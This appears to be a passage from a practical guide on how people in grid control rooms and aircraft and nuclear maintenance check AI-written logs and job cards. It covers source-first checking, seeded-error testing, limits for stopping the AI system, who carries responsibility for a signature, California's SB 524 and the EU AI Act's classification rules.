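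People should always check identifiers, values with their units, negations, cautions and permissions at the source, whichever group these items are in. A program can find identifiers and values by their digits, but searching for "not" won't find a negation that has been left out. The program therefore has to select every instruction about equipment, however it is worded. A missing caution also leaves no text to search for, so a checker can find it only by opening the source procedure and seeing which cautions it contains.

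A simple rule, such as placing every statement that names a piece of equipment in one of the upper two groups, is safer than having a language model sort the statements. The model could put a switching instruction among the deliveries, where nobody is likely to look at it again. With the rule, people will check some harmless statements, which takes a few minutes per shift.

### Source first, AI wording second

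For the most dangerous statements, the checker should hear the recording before seeing what the AI system wrote. For the instruction about breaker 412, the software would play the audio and ask which equipment the controller named and what the technician was to do with it. The checker would enter "412, do not close". The software would then show the log statement, "Technician told to close breaker 412", which contradicts the checker's entry.

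Someone who has already read "close breaker 412" expects to hear those words, and a "not" in noisy audio is short and easy to miss. None of the experiments with links compared listening first with reading first, so this is a judgement. In the table, hearing the source first takes two minutes per statement instead of one, which adds 30 minutes per shift. That is too much time to spend on checking every leak rate, but it seems reasonable for switching instructions.

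The controller who gave the instruction is the easiest person to ask, but they know what they meant to say and may hear it even if they said something else. A colleague on the same shift is a better choice for the most dangerous statements, although this takes them away from other work.

A maintenance technician who opens the approved task first can work from it directly. An AI-written job card is worth checking in full only if it does something the approved task doesn't, such as combining two tasks for one shutdown.

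A wrong entry can also cause harm before anyone checks it. In the earlier example, a colleague had breaker 412 closed at 14:50, and the correction came at 15:10. The control room can hold back each entry until somebody has checked it, or publish it at once with the label "not yet checked". Holding entries back could hide important news at a shift change, so the label is better for logs, along with a rule that nobody operates equipment based on an unchecked entry. The system should hold back maintenance instructions until somebody has checked them, because a technician can usually wait or use the manual.

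### When a second person has to check

Some trades already require a second person to check dangerous work. US airlines must list the maintenance tasks that could endanger a flight if done badly, and the person who did the work may not also carry out the required inspection. The European Part-145 rules for maintenance organisations require a method of catching errors after every critical task. In US nuclear plants, Appendix B to Part 50 of the federal nuclear regulations bars workers from inspecting their own work when it affects safety-related equipment.

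These rules concern inspection of the work, and an AI-written job card can undermine them. If the card gives 25 lb·ft where the manual gives 25 N·m, and the inspector reads the torque from the same card as the mechanic, both will accept a torque 36% too high. The inspector should therefore work from the approved manual.

A second person who checks a log should not see the first person's result. If a log has 20 errors and the first checker catches 70%, 6 remain. The errors that one person misses are probably harder to find, so the second checker might catch only 40% of them, which would leave about 4 errors, compared with about 2 if the second checker also caught 70%. A second check of the 30 most dangerous statements in the illustration takes another hour per shift. Checking a whole log twice is hard to justify, and few plants will want a second check beyond the tasks for which their trade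 already requires a second person.

On the North American grid, the most important second check takes place during the call. NERC's *COM-002-4* requires operators to repeat spoken instructions. If the repetition is wrong, the sender must give the instruction again. If nobody answers or the receiver didn't understand, the sender must take some other action. Snohomish PUD's *Communications*, the rules of a public utility in Washington State, also requires the two people to identify themselves and the system operator to speak directly to the employee in charge of the switch.

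An AI-written transcript comes after this exchange and can't replace any part of it. But software can check every switching call for the instruction, the repetition and the confirmation, and send the call to a person if one seems to be missing.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Communications Reliability Standards*, the order that approved this standard, also describes training and a yearly assessment of whether operators follow the protocols. Transcripts would make that assessment much faster. But a recogniser can add a confirmation that nobody spoke or omit a real one, so the assessor should listen to the audio before recording a failure against anyone. The assessor should also listen to a random sample of the calls whose transcripts show no failure.

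### Searching the source for omissions

Checking the recordings for anything missing from the log takes time. If a shift's recordings contain 90 minutes of speech and the log's links cover 25 of them, that leaves 65 minutes to play, most of which will be routine.

The checker could play a random fifth of it instead, or 13 minutes. If the log omits three important calls, the chance that the sample misses all three is about

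0.8³ ≈ 51%.

A random sample is therefore a poor way to find omissions in tonight's log, although samples from many shifts show how often the AI system omits something. It makes more sense to listen first to all the unlinked speech from switching operations, alarms and shift changes, and to any stretch where a second recogniser found speech but the main one didn't. Checkers can spend any remaining time on a random sample.

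Omissions from a maintenance instruction are easier to find because the approved task has numbered steps. If the actuator procedure has nine steps and a warning, the job card has to cover all ten. A program can count the steps, and a person decides whether a card with eight steps has merged two or left one out. The planner should also look through the manufacturer's current list of service bulletins once per job, in case the search missed one.

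### How many errors remain

A plant can estimate how many errors its checkers miss by deliberately adding known errors, called seeded errors, to a record.

Seeded errors should never go into a live record, where a false statement such as "breaker 412 is open" could kill someone. They should go into copies of old records that look like ordinary work but can't reach the operating log. Checkers should know that such tests take place, but not which records are tests. If each copy has ten statements, one of them a seeded error, then testing with 40 errors adds 400 statements to check. At a minute and a half each, this takes ten hours, which a plant could spread over three months.

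Suppose the checkers find 28 of the 40 seeded errors, or 70%. With so few errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 82%. The total can also hide large differences between types of error:

| Seeded error | Placed | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong digit or unit | 20 | 19 |
| Lost "not" | 10 | 6 |
| Missing caution | 10 | 3 |
| **Total** | **40** | **28** |

In this illustration, the checkers are very good at checking digits and poor at noticing missing cautions. Ten cautions are too few to measure how poor, since the interval for 3 out of 10 runs from about 11% to 60%. But a plant should change how people look for cautions without waiting for a better estimate.

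The number of errors left after checking is

errors left = statements × error rate × (1 − share caught).

For 1,000 statements, of which 2% are wrong, this gives:

| Share caught | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 11 | 9 |
| 70% | 14 | 6 |
| 82% | About 16 | About 4 |

At 200 statements a day, six errors per 1,000 statements means more than one wrong statement a day in a log that somebody has checked, not counting omissions.

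In daily use, nobody knows the true error rate, but it can be estimated from the share of seeded errors that checkers catch. If checkers corrected 14 real errors last month and catch 70% of seeded ones, there were probably about 14 / 0.7 = 20 real errors, and about 6 are still in the log. This estimate holds only if real errors are as easy to find as seeded ones. Invented errors tend to be cruder than real ones, so the best seeds are copies of real errors from the trial.

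### Recording the check

The system should record whether each statement was checked at the source, read without the source, or not checked, because a single "approved" at the end of a log doesn't show how many recordings the checker played, if any. It should also store the checker's name, the time, and the stretch of audio they played or the page and revision they opened. The software can fill in almost all of this automatically, so it takes little of the checker's time.

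The larger drawback is that these data can damage staff's trust, because they also show how fast each person works. Staff who expect managers to use the data for discipline may let the audio play while they do something else. The plant should agree with staff beforehand on who may see individual results and for what purpose.

Corrections go beside the AI system's first output, which stays readable. For a switching instruction or a job card, the checker also has to phone anyone who may already have acted on the wrong version, and record the call.

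### When to stop

If a wrong instruction gets past the checkers and reaches someone at the equipment, the plant should suspend that use of the AI system at once and find out why, whatever the average error rate. For less serious errors, it can set a limit on a regular sample. Suppose reviewers check 300 random statements a month, and the plant can live with an error rate of 0.5% but not with 2%:

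| Stop if the sample has | Chance of stopping at 0.5% | Chance of stopping at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more errors | About 19% | About 94% |
| 4 or more errors | About 7% | About 85% |

The stricter limit catches a bad system more often, but it also stops an acceptable one about twice a year. Which limit is better depends on how disruptive it is to stop the system. Operators then have to write the log themselves, so they need to keep in practice, perhaps by doing one shift a month without the AI system. The plant should also repeat the 300-statement test whenever the supplier changes the recogniser or the language model, because the old results apply to a different system.

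Some signs of failure appear before a limit is reached. If checkers open only 9 of the 30 recordings they have to hear, they are mostly not following the procedure. Approving statements too quickly is another sign. Thirty 15-second clips last 7.5 minutes, so someone who plays them at normal speed and approves all thirty statements after 3 minutes has heard at most 40% of the audio.

Corrections may fall because checkers are missing more errors, even if the AI system is making as many as before. Suppose checkers corrected 14 errors in January, when they were catching 70% of seeded errors, and only 7 in June, when they were catching 35%. The estimated total is 20 errors in both months, so the AI system hasn't improved, and the checkers missed 13 errors in June, compared with 6 in January.

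When this happens, the plant should look first at the workload, because a reminder to be careful does little to help someone who has two hours of checking to do in twenty minutes.

### Whose signature it is

Existing rules in these trades hold people and companies responsible, whatever software they use. Part 43 of the US aviation regulations requires anyone who maintains an aircraft to follow the manufacturer's current manual or other methods acceptable to the FAA. The person who approves the work signs the maintenance record, and by signing approves the aircraft's return to service for that work. A mechanic who uses a wrong torque value from an AI assistant has departed from the manual, even if the assistant's answer linked to the right page.

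The European Part-145 rules require a maintenance organisation either to copy the maintenance data accurately onto its work cards or to refer precisely to the task in the manual. An AI-written card seems to count as a copy, so the organisation would have to make sure it is accurate. A card that only refers to the approved task avoids the need for this check. Once authorised staff have verified that the work was done properly, they issue a certificate of release to service on the organisation's behalf.

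Under Appendix B, the owner of a US nuclear plant may delegate quality assurance work but stays responsible for it. Authorised people must review and approve instructions before anyone uses them, and inspection records must identify the inspector and the result. *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues, 2023), a review from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, found that the US nuclear rules did not explicitly address AI and that the requirements would depend on each system's purpose. At the time, plants used AI only for work unrelated to safety. An assistant that finds a page may well still count as unrelated to safety. If its text becomes the work instruction for a safety-related pump, the ordinary approval rules should apply.

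Who pays after an accident is a separate question that depends on contracts and national law. A company may be able to recover money from its supplier, but that doesn't change whose name is on the release.

A signature also means little, and is unfair to the signer, if they had no time to check. The manager should therefore sign for the procedure itself, including the hours allowed for checking, the statements left unchecked and the limits for stopping. After an accident, an investigator can then see whether a checker skipped a recording or was never given time to play it.

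### Police reports in California

Few laws deal specifically with records drafted by AI. California's governor signed one for police reports in October 2025, according to Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*, which cites the broadcaster KQED. According to the law firm LCW's *SB 524 — Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025), every page must name the AI program and carry the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence."

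According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, the act requires the officer to sign the report to verify that it is accurate. The police agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report, and the draft doesn't count as the officer's own statement. An analysis for the California Legislature defines the first draft as the text that AI alone produced, before anyone edited it. An audit trail has to identify who used the AI program and which footage went into the report.

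The law doesn't apply to control rooms or maintenance, but its rule on drafts would suit both, since they too should keep the AI system's first output.

The signature rule is weaker because an officer who read only the draft leaves the same signature as one who watched all the footage. The audit trail leads to the footage as a whole, so a reader who doubts one sentence still has to search for the right moment. A plant that copies the California rules should add links for individual statements and a record of which statements someone checked. The label on every page is easy to add, but in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, general warnings had much less effect than evidence about specific claims.

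### The European AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets further duties for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. These systems must automatically record events as they run. A company that uses one must keep the records it controls for at least six months, and must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act specifically mentions that these people should be able to stay aware of automation bias. The company must suspend use of the system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. A control room that records each check, seeds errors and sets limits for stopping would already be doing much of this.

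These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. If a system is already on the market by the relevant date, the duties apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

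Any company that uses AI at work, whether or not the AI is high-risk, already has a milder duty to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, though it doesn't have to guarantee any particular level. This training could usefully teach checkers which errors they can't find by following a link.

It is unclear whether transcription tools and maintenance assistants count as high-risk. In critical infrastructure, the Act covers only safety components. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exclude systems that merely inform or support people, such as one that answers questions from a technical guide to network maintenance. But they include a tool that translates live between a road traffic control centre and drivers, because safe operation depends on the two sides understanding each other.

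By analogy, a tool that writes a grid company's log after the event probably falls outside the high-risk category. If a dispatcher reads the live transcript to learn what a field crew said, the same tool looks much more like the translator. The draft's examples for electricity are hard to reconcile, because it treats a system that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability as high-risk, but not one that flags anomalies for an operator to check.

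The draft also limits this category to companies that an EU country has formally identified as critical, and leaves out AI systems in nuclear energy production. AI in aircraft and trains can come under product rules instead. The July regulation requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes civil aviation rules on AI safety components.

The July regulation also changed the definition of a safety component, after the draft guidelines had appeared. The definition excludes systems used only for aspects of user assistance unrelated to safety, but includes systems whose failure would endanger health and safety. A supplier will probably call a maintenance assistant "user assistance". That seems reasonable if the assistant finds spare parts, but much less reasonable if it writes the steps for isolating a pump from its power supply.

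Even a system within a listed use can be exempt if it does only a narrow or preparatory task. The draft's examples include searching and linking documents, and software that connects a person's finished conclusions to the evidence so that others can trace them. A program that adds provenance links to a log written by an operator would fit that description well. The exemption doesn't cover a component of a larger system that influences the decision, so a supplier can't avoid the rules by selling the search and the answer as two products. The law firm Cuatrecasas points out that sign-off by a person doesn't determine the classification either, because it depends on the system's intended purpose.

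The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. The Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy. Until then, a buyer should get the supplier's classification in writing, with the reasons for it and the exact uses it covers. The buyer should ask again if operators start to rely on the tool during live work.
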